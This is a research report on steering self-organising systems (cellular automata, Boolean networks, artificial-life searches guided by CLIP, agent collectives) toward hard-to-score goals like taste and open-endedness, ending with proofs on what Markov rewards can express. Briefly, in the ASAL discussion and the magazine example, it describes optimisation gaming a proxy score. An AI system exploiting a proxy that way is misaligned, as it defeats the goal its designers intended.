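# Steering self-organising AI systems toward goals that resist a single score, such as taste and open-ended quality

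## What is being steered, and toward what

In a self-organising system, overall order arises from interaction or selection among the parts, without any part containing a plan for the whole. Natural examples include flocks of birds and the stripes on animal coats. Researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemistry) build artificial ones, from grids of simple cells to groups of language models that exchange messages. Steering such a system means changing its rules, its surroundings, how it selects among its own products or the feedback it receives, so that it tends toward results someone wants.

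Some goals come with a measurement, such as how closely a pattern matches a given picture, but many do not. People can recognise a well-made story or a fresh line of research, and can often defend their judgement, but they cannot write a test in advance that would settle the question. Relevant research comes from several fields with different vocabularies, so the terms need defining first. Much of the experimental evidence on judging quality comes from single language or image models, which are not self-organising systems, so the findings may not hold for systems that are.

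### Order without a planner

The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave the term "self-organising" its modern use. *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) argued, against a common view, that a determinate machine, one whose present state fixes its next, can still undergo spontaneous changes of internal organisation. In a later passage, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces, Ashby reasoned that systems in general go to equilibrium, and that most of the states a system could be in are not equilibria. A system on its way to equilibrium therefore passes from many possible states to few, and so "rejects some states, by leaving them", while it keeps another by staying there. Ashby called this selection and held that every machine performs it. His equilibrium is now called an attractor, which is a state or cycle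 of states toward which a system's dynamics carry it. For a marble in a bowl, the attractor is rest at the bottom.

*Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) points out an awkward consequence of this argument. If a system has an attractor, and an observer chooses to call that attractor organised, then the system increases its own organisation just by running. Almost any system, including the marble, therefore counts as self-organising.

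Whether a system counts as self-organising can depend on how an observer groups its states. *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (Gershenson and Heylighen, 2003) gives the example of a system with four possible states, whose probabilities shift from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy, the usual measure of disorder, expresses how uncertain an observer is about which state the system is in. Over the four states, it rises from about 1.72 to 1.97 bits. But if an observer groups the first two states together and the last two together, the probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6, and entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.97. The same change is therefore disorganisation at one level of description and self-organisation at the other. Gershenson and Heylighen concluded that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems rather than a class of systems.

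Some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle, as Cosma Shalizi notes in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, so Ashby's claim about "every machine" is too strong. Ashby (1962) later denied, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, that a machine can ever change its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that takes present states into future ones. If the rule seems to change as the system runs, the observer had the wrong rule. If an outside input changes it, the system is not organising itself. Shalizi doubts that most people who use the term mean this, which seems right, but the second case matters for steering because whoever steers is an outside input. Steering can still differ in degree, between dictating the result and setting conditions under which the parts produce it.

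This report's working definition calls a system self-organising when an observer perceives a pattern in its many components, and that pattern arises from their collective behaviour without any central authority, inside or outside the system, imposing it. The definition follows Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, adds a practical test of whether the description is useful, which it usually is when someone cares about both the pattern and the parts that make it. The marble doesn't meet the definition because it has no parts that interact.

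The plainest example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. At every step, each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. In the Game of Life, the best known, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, an empty cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is empty at the next step. Three live cells in a row, alone on the grid, become a column of three, then a row again, and keep alternating for ever. This cycle is an attractor, though rows and columns appear nowhere in the rules. Gershenson and colleagues don't count the early self-reproducing cellular automata as self-organising, because a central controller builds the structure step by step.

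In an evolving population, candidates (programs, designs, strategies) produce varied copies of themselves, and some leave more copies than others. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009), a study of evolving populations of software agents, classes such a population as self-organising because the process that organises it is part of the system. If a person picks the survivors in each generation, the population is self-organising in this sense only when the system is defined to include that person.

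The third example is a collective of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, call tools and act over many steps. In this case, the agents also read and answer what other agents write. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite MoltBook, a large community of such agents whose behaviour drifts over time and adapts to incentives. They also warn that agents with harmless individual incentives may settle into a harmful equilibrium, which is an unintended attractor. These agents differ greatly from cells in a grid because each has the habits of a trained model, so results from cellular automata apply to them only by analogy. The field of guided self-organisation studies how to bring any of these kinds of dynamics to a chosen configuration.

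### A magazine that counts clicks

Suppose an online magazine wants to publish good stories and counts clicks. A judge is any person or model that evaluates a system's outputs, such as an editor who reads two drafts and picks the better one. The click count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about. If the publisher decides to maximise monthly clicks, the magazine has a scalar objective, which is a goal expressed as a single number, where higher is better.

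The magazine could now use a learning program to write its headlines. The program's policy is the model or rule that turns a story into a headline, and training adjusts this policy. Its reward is the number it receives for each headline and learns to increase, which in this case is the number of clicks.

People often confuse these terms. A click count measures clicks, and becomes a proxy only because somebody wanted good stories. Using a human judge doesn't remove the proxy. If the magazine drops clicks and trains the program on the editor's marks out of ten, the marks become the proxy. They may be a better one, but they are still distinct from the quality of the stories. What the program comes to favour can also differ from the reward. Sheth and colleagues use the standard comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and left them with a liking for sugar that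 once served that end. A headline program might likewise come to favour question marks because they used to earn clicks, and still favour them after readers have tired of them.

### Three accounts of taste

Taste here means the ability to tell better from worse where no agreed test exists. The word has become common in the technology industry, but the designer and writer Celine Nguyen complains in her August 2026 essay *Why We Like Things* that those who invoke it often fail to explain it. She contrasts two periods. In the earlier one, Marissa Mayer, then an executive at Google, had her team test 41 shades of blue against one another, a pure case of steering by a scalar objective. More recently, Shopify co-founder Tobi Lütke said he was "comfortable with the unquantifiable things". Three accounts differ on what a system with taste would have to do.

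Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (reprinted in Lander University's *Readings in the History of Æsthetics* as *Æsthetic Principles Are Universal*) bases the standard on the joint verdict of critics who have training and practice and have rid themselves of prejudice. Even these critics still differ somewhat with age, temperament and culture. Hume illustrates his account with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. On this account, a system succeeds when qualified critics, taken together, prefer what it makes.

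One difficulty is deciding who qualifies as a critic without already knowing which works are good. Another is that social class determines taste, as the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued, in Nguyen's summary. If so, agreement among critics may show only that they come from the same class. Nguyen finds this view too jaded and prefers Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, on which people can't prove a judgement of taste and have to persuade others to agree with it. On that reading it still makes sense to argue about quality, but an engineer who needs a panel of critics must still choose its members.

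A second account defines taste as a settled disposition to reject most things. It suits an industry in which producing drafts costs almost nothing; Nguyen observes that generative AI is shifting knowledge work from production to selection. On this account, a system succeeds if it rejects nearly everything it generates, without lowering its standard when it is short of material. This is easy to check by counting rejections and testing whether the same draft gets the same answer twice. But the criterion is too easy to satisfy. Ashby's machines also reject most of their possible states, and a filter that discarded every story without the letter q would be both severe and consistent. Selectiveness therefore seems to be only one requirement of taste.

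The third account treats taste as foresight about which choice will turn out better. An editor has it if readers still return to the stories she buys ten years later, and a scientist has it if the problems he picks prove fruitful. The system succeeds if its early choices turn out better than the alternatives. This account is suited to testing because choices can be checked against later results, and researchers have built a benchmark on it. It still needs a measure of "better", and any measure of later success (citations, sales, survival in print) is again a proxy. The comparison is also uneven, because the stories the editor bought had her magazine behind them, while those she turned down may never be published, so nobody learns how they would have fared.

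The accounts can overlap. Hume's tasters were in effect predicting what would be found at the bottom of the cask, and he took the long admiration of Homer as evidence of real merit. The accounts differ on a case like a strange first novel that every qualified critic of its year dismisses and the next generation admires. A system that chose this novel has failed by the critics' joint verdict at the time but succeeded as a forecaster. Under the rejection account, one cannot judge the system without seeing what else it turned away.

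### Open-endedness

Taste concerns the worth of single choices. The other goal, continuing originality, is a property of a whole sequence of outputs, and it has a formal definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. They call those things artifacts; they may be designs, papers or game-playing strategies. The observer has seen the artifacts up to time *t* and uses them to predict a later one, produced at time *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. Novelty is then the condition

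$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and choose any future artifact. Further on there is always another that the observer, knowing no more than at that moment, would find harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

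Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer's knowledge grows, and the observer predicts the artifact better after seeing more of the earlier sequence. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading a research laboratory's papers. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but each paper they read makes the next one easier to understand.

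Television noise is the usual example of what the definition rules out, and it takes two forms. Plain static fails the first condition because an observer can learn its statistics, after which no later frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to randomly chosen channels fails the second condition. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the channels already seen don't help predict the next one, so the observer's predictions never improve.

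Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. An oracle who already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing novel in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, whereas experts keep seeing moves they did not expect and can learn from. A weaker player eventually stops being able to learn from AlphaGo, and for that player it is no longer open-ended. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, a single agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible task variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They call such a system finitely open-ended. No experiment can establish more than that, because the novelty condition covers an endless future. They also concede that the learnability condition is strict, and suggest a weaker version in which more history is unlikely to make prediction worse.

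Neither inequality contains a term for merit. The observer's interests enter through the choice of prediction error, so a student who cares about methods and ignores typefaces will count only surprises about methods. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy both conditions and still end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They consider it an open problem how to direct an open-ended system toward any objective while keeping it open-ended. Sheth and colleagues add that the system and its environment both change as it runs, so guidance that worked early on may stop working.

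### Representing, judging, driving

The difficulty divides into three questions: whether anyone can represent the goal in a form a machine can use, such as a number or a list of criteria; whether a person or model can judge results against it; and whether that judgement can drive the system without becoming less useful. Answering yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next.

Hume separated the first two questions. He wrote that people seek a standard of taste, meaning "a rule" for reconciling their sentiments or "at least, a decision" between them (Hume Texts Online). The magazine's editor may be able to decide between two drafts without having a rule to offer. The third question arises even if her decisions are excellent, because she formed her judgement on stories whose authors were trying to write well. A program that trains on her marks will produce stories fitted to whatever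 she tends to mark highly, and her record with the old kind of story is weak evidence of how well she will judge the new kind. If the program is also open-ended, it will keep producing work she could not have predicted, and she will have to keep learning from that work to judge it at all.

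## How cellular and simulated-life systems are guided to a target

Guided self-organisation tries to balance design against self-organisation. *Guiding the Self-organization of Random Boolean Networks* (Gershenson, 2010) credits this aim to the complexity researcher Mikhail Prokopenko. Most systems have several attractors, and would have others under slightly different rules. The practical task is to find conditions under which the system reaches the desired one.

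Gros (2013), in *Generating functionals for guided self-organization*, places the field between two extremes. At one extreme, engineers specify a rocket's flight in detail and correct every deviation. At the other, Newton's laws produce the spiral arms of a galaxy, which serve no purpose. Detailed control suits the rocket because its correct behaviour is known, but for a self-organising system, Gros remarks, "if we knew what the system is supposed to do, we would be done". He instead separates quantities that change quickly, such as the activity of each neuron in a network, from parameters that change slowly or not at all. Setting the slow parameters influences the fast activity without dictating any step of it.

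### Levers in a small network

A Boolean network is a simple example of what can be adjusted to steer a system. Each node is either on or off, and at every step a table determines its next state from the last states of certain other nodes. Suppose two nodes, A and B, copy each other. If both start on or both start off, they stay that way. If they start in different states, they swap states at every step. This network therefore has three attractors, the states or cycles it can settle into, and the starting state alone determines which one it reaches.

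Changing a local rule changes the attractors themselves. If B takes the opposite of A's last state instead of copying it, the network cycles through all four possible states in a fixed order, whatever the start. A designer can also set a boundary condition, which is something held fixed from outside. Under the original copying rules, holding A on soon turns B on too. A temporary signal during the run can also work. If both nodes are off, holding A on for a single step and then releasing it leaves both on permanently. The last method is selection, in which a designer generates many networks, keeps those with the wanted attractor and varies them again.

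The random networks that Gershenson studies work in the same way, but their connections and tables are set at random. A network with 40 nodes has about a trillion possible states. Because that number is finite and each state has exactly one successor, the network must eventually repeat a state and then cycle. Biologists use such networks to model gene regulation, with attractors corresponding to cell types. Humans have roughly 25,000 genes but only about 300 cell types.

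In networks this large, Gershenson steers toward a general kind of behaviour instead of a particular attractor. In an ordered network, most nodes stop changing and disturbances die out, while in a chaotic network disturbances spread widely. The critical regime lies near the boundary between the two, where a network can respond to a change and still preserve most of its existing behaviour. Two numbers largely determine where that boundary falls: *K*, the average number of nodes that each node takes input from, and *p*, the probability that a table entry is "on".

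Suppose something flips one node. Every node that reads it now looks at a different row of its table, and the two rows hold different entries with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Since a node feeds *K* others on average, one flip causes about 2*p*(1 − *p*)*K* more. The boundary is where that product equals one:

$$K_c = \frac{1}{2p(1-p)}$$

With evenly mixed tables (*p* = 0.5), the critical value is 2 inputs per node. With *p* = 0.8 it rises to about 3.1, so a network with three inputs per node is slightly ordered instead of chaotic, as it would be with even tables.

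Gershenson lists eight ways to guide such networks. Four move the boundary by changing *p*, changing *K*, using more rules in which one input overrides the others, or fixing the state of some nodes. The other four widen the critical regime by giving a few nodes most of the connections, dividing the network into modules, duplicating nodes, or having different parts perform the same function. Nobody had studied the last method in these networks when he wrote, and he concedes that complexity does not seem to require criticality.

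The levers also exist outside simulations. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gershenson, 2019) describes a trial in a Mexico City metro station where passengers used to push into trains before others could leave. Signs on the platform showed where the doors would stop and asked people to leave that space free. The signs changed only how passengers interacted, and passengers began to queue, which the designers had neither suggested nor expected.

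Designers usually turn even a general principle into a number to minimise. Gros describes a single simulated neuron that adjusts its own sensitivity and threshold so that its firing rates, over time, follow a distribution the designer has chosen. It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. When the chosen distribution has two peaks, the neuron can match only one at a time, and if it adapts fast enough, it jumps between them at random. The designer did not specify this jumping, which results from the neuron's inability to match the whole distribution.

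### Growing a picture from one cell

A particular picture is a harder target than a regime, because someone must find a local rule that produces it when thousands of cells apply the rule repeatedly. Earlier researchers often searched for rules by selection. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) describes how they used genetic algorithms, which breed and mutate candidate rules, to find automata that grow a given shape and maintain it despite damage. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) made the rule trainable instead. Their neural cellular automaton replaces the lookup table with a small neural network that is the same in every cell.

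Each cell in this design holds 16 numbers. Four give its visible colour and opacity. The other twelve have no assigned meaning, so the cells can learn to use them to signal each other. At each step, two fixed filters measure how each number changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood. These measurements and the cell's own numbers make 48 inputs to a network with 128 hidden units. The network returns 16 numbers, which the cell adds to its state. Mordvintsev and colleagues let each cell update with a probability of one half at each step, so the cells can't rely on a shared clock.

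Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, write the update as

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + f_\theta(X_i^t)$$

where $x_i^t$ is the state of cell *i* at step *t*, $X_i^t$ contains the states in its neighbourhood, and *f* is the shared network with adjustable weights *θ*. Training starts from one seed cell, runs the automaton for a randomly varied number of steps *T*, and compares the visible part of the grid, $\tilde X^T$, with the target picture *Y*:

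$$\theta_Y = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde X^T - Y\rVert^2\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is the loss, the sum of squared differences between the two pictures. The cell states vary continuously, unlike the live and dead cells of the Game of Life, so an algorithm can work backwards through the steps and calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the final picture. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

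During training, the target picture guides the automaton from outside. When the trained automaton runs, no cell receives the picture or its own position in it, and the cells build the picture by exchanging information with their neighbours. The automaton therefore meets the working definition of self-organisation, even though its designer chose the result.

Training constrains only the behaviour of the automaton that the loss measures. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that when they trained patterns only to grow, some later exploded or decayed. Training the patterns to last longer as well eased the problem, and they often regrew damaged parts without being trained to.

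*Neural Cellular Automata Model of Pattern Formation* trains automata on textures such as zebra stripes. Its loss compares general appearance instead of checking for an exact copy, so many different arrangements of stripes can score well. This is closer to how a person would judge the result, but it still starts from a sample image.

Small adjustments to a trained automaton's weights can also steer what it grows. Hartl and colleagues froze the weights of an automaton that grew a fish emoji, then trained two adjustments to them, one for width and one for height. Each has 320 parameters, about 2.6 per cent of the network's total. Turning these adjustments up or down resized the fish, including to sizes absent from training. The same adjustments then resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher without further training, because the automata for all three shared a set of base weights. A similar attempt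 to transfer the ability to regenerate produced no adjustment that worked generally.

### Goals supplied during the run

In the standard setup, one set of weights grows one picture. *StampCA conditional neural cellular automata* instead stores the target design in the cells' starting states, so a single rule can grow many designs, even side by side in the same world.

In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) encode a goal as numbers that influence the cells at every step, so the operator can redirect the automaton while it is growing. In some cases the automaton also generalised to situations outside its training. It maintained its performance even when only some of the cells received the goal, presumably because the others picked up the goal's effects from their neighbours.

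In *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*, Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues (2026) trained one automaton to outline organs, muscles and bones in medical scans. Every cell receives a short list of numbers, called a task vector, that scales its updates. Changing the vector changes which structure the automaton outlines. The automaton's average Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with a correct outline to 1 for a perfect match, was 0.845 on 15 structures from training and 0.604 on six new ones. MedSAM, a conventional model with more than 400 times as many parameters, scored 0.758 and 0.734 on the same two sets.

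To make a task vector for a new structure, Kalkhof and colleagues ran a genetic search that compared the automaton's outlines with a labelled scan. The search needed only one such scan, but the scan had to show the correct outline. Performance was weakest on the stomach and bladder, which vary greatly in shape. An online magazine that wants good stories has no equivalent correct answer to compare them with, so this kind of signal would help only after somebody had found another way to score the results.

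### Scoring a simulation against a sentence

A model that relates images to text can remove the need for an exact answer. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on a very large collection of images and accompanying text from the internet. It turns each image or sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is always the same. Training drew the embeddings of matching images and texts together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart, so the similarity between an image's embedding and a sentence's estimates how well the sentence fits the image.

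A program can score how well a simulation matches the words "a caterpillar" by running the simulation, drawing its state as an image, embedding the image and the words, and computing the similarity of the two embeddings. This requires no reference picture of a caterpillar. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) built three searches on such scores in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* and named the method ASAL.

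The search covers five families of simulation. Boids are bird-like objects that steer by their neighbours, and Particle Life consists of coloured particles that attract and repel one another. The Life-like automata are the 262,144 possible rules of the same general form as the Game of Life, and Lenia is a continuous version of that game. The fifth family is the neural cellular automaton. The search adjusts *θ*, which here stands for everything that defines one simulation, such as its rule and starting state. $I_T(\theta)$ is the embedding of the image after *T* steps, and angle brackets denote similarity.

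The first search looks for a simulation that matches a prompt, or a sequence of prompts at different times:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_T\left[\langle I_T(\theta),\ \text{text}(\text{prompt}_T)\rangle\right]$$

In Lenia, Boids and Particle Life, Kumar and colleagues found simulations whose final images, judged by eye, resembled the prompts. They attributed many failures to families of simulation that could not produce the requested form. With neural cellular automata, they could also specify a sequence of states over time. Given the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells", the search found a rule under which a cell divides.

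The second search looks for a simulation that keeps producing novelty:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\langle I_T(\theta),\ I_{T'}(\theta)\rangle\right]$$

The formula compares the image at each moment with the most similar earlier image and penalises the resemblance, so a simulation that freezes or repeats itself scores badly. Kumar and colleagues tested every Life-like rule and found the Game of Life, famous for its rich behaviour, among the top 5 per cent. This result is encouraging, but the test is not demanding, because the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules. They did not run this search in Lenia or Boids, where preliminary experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain.

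This score measures less than open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it. It samples 32 moments from a fixed run of 2,048 steps, and it doesn't require that an observer be able to learn from the sequence, as their definition does. A television switching among unrelated channels would score well as long as each picture differed from all the earlier ones.

The third search looks for a set of simulations that covers many behaviours:

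$$\{\theta_0^*,\dots,\theta_n^*\} = \arg\min\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta,T}\left[\max_{\theta'\neq\theta}\langle I_T(\theta),\ I_T(\theta')\rangle\right]$$

Kumar and colleagues searched for a set of simulations in which each differs from its nearest neighbour, a goal related to quality-diversity search. They kept a population of 8,192 simulations, repeatedly adding 32 mutated copies and removing the 32 least distinctive members. In Lenia, this produced many previously unseen forms that resemble cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, the search rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake and circle.

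When Kumar and colleagues compared images by their raw pixels instead of their CLIP embeddings, the third search produced less meaningful variety, but another image model, DINOv2, did almost as well as CLIP. They judged this by looking at the results, and report no test with independent viewers. Their claim that the searches find things people would consider interesting therefore rests on their stated assumption that CLIP's embeddings "act as a proxy for a human's representation".

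### When a model or an audience chooses the next target

In ASAL, the researcher has to choose the prompt before seeing what the simulation can do. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASAL++, in which a person supplies only the first prompt. CLIP guides the search for a Lenia simulation that matches it. Gemma-3, a small model that accepts images and text, then receives a video of the result and proposes the next target. Each new search starts from the best simulation of the previous round.

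Baid and colleagues tried two versions, each with nine initial prompts and eight rounds of search. One version targets only the newest prompt, and the other targets the whole list of prompts in order. They measured novelty as one minus the similarity between an image and its closest predecessor in the same simulation.

| What the search must match | Average novelty | Change from first to last round |
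|---|---|---|
| Newest prompt only | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.009 ± 0.004 |
| Whole list of prompts | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

The first version produced more variety from round to round, but later forms often did not resemble earlier ones. The second gave more coherent histories, such as a microbe that became a cluster and then began to move, but novelty did not clearly increase. It could also get stuck: after starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. The model's own tendencies also shaped the targets. When the initial prompt was "a pepperoni pizza", it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence" instead of anything related to pizza.

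The evaluation has three weaknesses. CLIP supplies both the score that guides the search and the measure of novelty, so a blind spot in CLIP would affect both. The novelty measure also compares images within one simulation, while the more striking claim is about variety between rounds, which Baid and colleagues judged by eye. Finally, the last simulation comes after eight rounds of search and the first after only one, so the small gain in the first version may be partly due to the extra search. A run with the same amount of search on the original prompt would help show how much.

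*Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user sets the target by typing a phrase, such as "gather like magnets". A language encoder, trained on 100 pairs of phrases and settings, converts the phrase into starting values for a swarm of particles. An evolutionary search then tests 16 variants per generation and favours those that score closest to the phrase under CLIP, an image-text model. The user can pick preferred results to seed the next generation, or rewrite the phrase at any point.

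In a laboratory study with ten participants, the language-driven system beat manual adjustment of the settings on CLIP similarity, user ratings and number of preferences for three test prompts ("Jellyfish", "Galaxy" and "Eye"). Scores and satisfaction also rose as participants refined their prompts over three rounds. The CLIP comparison is weak evidence, because only the language-driven system was searching for a high CLIP score. The ratings and preferences are better evidence because they do not depend on CLIP, but they come from only ten people and three prompts. Those prompts also name things with a familiar outline, which makes them an easier test than a phrase like "something that feels alive".

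Li and colleagues also exhibited the system as a game at Tsinghua University. Visitors' creatures entered a shared world, where they could merge, repel one another or hold territory. The software grouped the accumulated phrases and behaviours into themes, derived "collective rules" from them and fed these back into the simulation. Many visitors could therefore steer the simulation at once, but the account of the exhibition does not include any measurement of whether the shared world became more interesting or closer to what they wanted.

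Designers have steered cells that exchange information only with their neighbours toward chosen pictures, outlines and sequences of events. In each of these trained or searched systems, a computer could score each candidate. CLIP widens the range of possible targets from exact pictures to anything a caption can describe, but its score is still a proxy for what people find lifelike or interesting. In the single-prompt searches, ASAL scores only the final image. A swarm that briefly looks like a caterpillar at the end can therefore score as high as one that has been crawling all along, and a search that optimises the score hard enough may favour the brief resemblance, a case of overoptimisation. Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a model that processes video. The score could then reflect movement, though people would still have to check whether the movement it favours looks lifelike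 to them.

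## When one number can represent a goal

The artificial-life searches in the previous section each raised or lowered one number. Such a number can measure the goal badly, as CLIP may when scoring how alive something looks. Some goals also have a structure that no single number can express, however good the measurement.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers in the field mostly assume that a single number can represent the agent's goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward that an agent receives over time.

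In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats needs many such abilities. In another example, an agent earns one point for each round pebble it collects, and to do this well it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help or found a company. They also argued that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, a trade-off between now and later, or an attitude to risk.

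The pebble example concerns how much ability a simple reward could produce. A publisher who wants good stories would ask instead whether any reward could express that wish. Most answers are proofs about a single agent in a simplified environment, but some depend only on how scores combine, so they also apply to self-organising systems.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking. An agent's history is the sequence of everything it observes and does. Since chance plays a part, a choice usually leads to a lottery, which is a list of possible histories with a probability for each. The goal ranks these lotteries. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward can express the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions, or axioms:

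- Completeness: of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
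- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s. Independence, the least obvious, requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. If a ranking meets these four axioms, every history can have a score, or utility, so that the better lottery always has the higher average score.

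The fifth axiom breaks that score into rewards for single steps. Write *t* for one step (an observation and an action), *h* for the history that follows it and *u* for the score. Then

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and *γ*(*t*) is a discount, which determines how much the rest of the history counts. This kind of reward, which depends only on the latest step, is a Markov reward. Without the fifth axiom, a designer could still reward each step by the amount it adds to the score of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that came before, so somebody has to remember it all.

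Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people's choices break von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can pursue an orderly goal erratically. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it helps less with taste, because an editor's choices are most of the evidence of her goal. If the goal belongs to a group, even transitivity is in doubt, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

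### Choices that depend on one another

Suppose each issue of the online magazine has two slots, and the editor wants one comic story and one sad story, in either order. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express a goal of this form. In the paper's version, an agent can take the same two actions in each of two states, and should take each action in exactly one state.

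The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let *c*₁ and *s*₁ be the rewards for a comic or a sad story in the first slot, and *c*₂ and *s*₂ the rewards in the second. If both acceptable issues earn the highest possible total, *M*, then

$$c_1+s_2 = M,\quad s_1+c_2 = M \quad\Rightarrow\quad (c_1+c_2)+(s_1+s_2) = 2M$$

The all-comic and all-sad issues therefore average *M*. Neither can earn more than *M*, the maximum, so both earn exactly *M*, and the reward can't separate them from the issues the editor wants. Letting the two acceptable totals differ slightly doesn't help. The acceptable pair always adds up to the same amount as the unacceptable pair, so the two acceptable issues can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

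The goal violates the fifth axiom because the editor wants a sad story after a comic one and a comic story after a sad one. Switching the first story from comic to sad therefore reverses the editor's ranking of what could follow.

The same arithmetic applies to space. Suppose a designer wants two neighbouring cells of a cellular automaton to be different colours and doesn't mind which is black. If the score is the sum of a separate mark for each cell, and both acceptable patterns get the highest total, then two black cells get that total too. The texture loss in the previous section avoids this problem because it compares the general appearance of the whole pattern.

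Such goals are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This trend may be a problem for someone steering toward originality, because the acceptable results may have little in common. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does, but a designer has to know the environment to use them.

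The remedy is to give the agent memory by including the first story in the record of its situation. The reward for the second story can then depend on the first, which makes the comic-and-sad goal easy to express. This gets harder as the history gets longer. With ten kinds of story and twelve slots there are a trillion possible sequences, so a designer needs a short summary of what matters in the past. One word is enough for the two-slot issue, but nobody knows what the summary would contain for a long novel.

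### Scores for steps, histories and policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward must rank imperfect policies correctly as well as make the right policy the best one, because learning programs seldom find the best policy in a complex environment. They accept that a Markov reward can make any single policy the best, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. But they find that Markov rewards cannot also rank the imperfect policies correctly for most tasks of three kinds.

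Some goals have several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace these rewards only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, it therefore cannot represent the goal of maximising the worst score, maximising the number of scores that reach a threshold, or maximising one score while keeping another above a limit.

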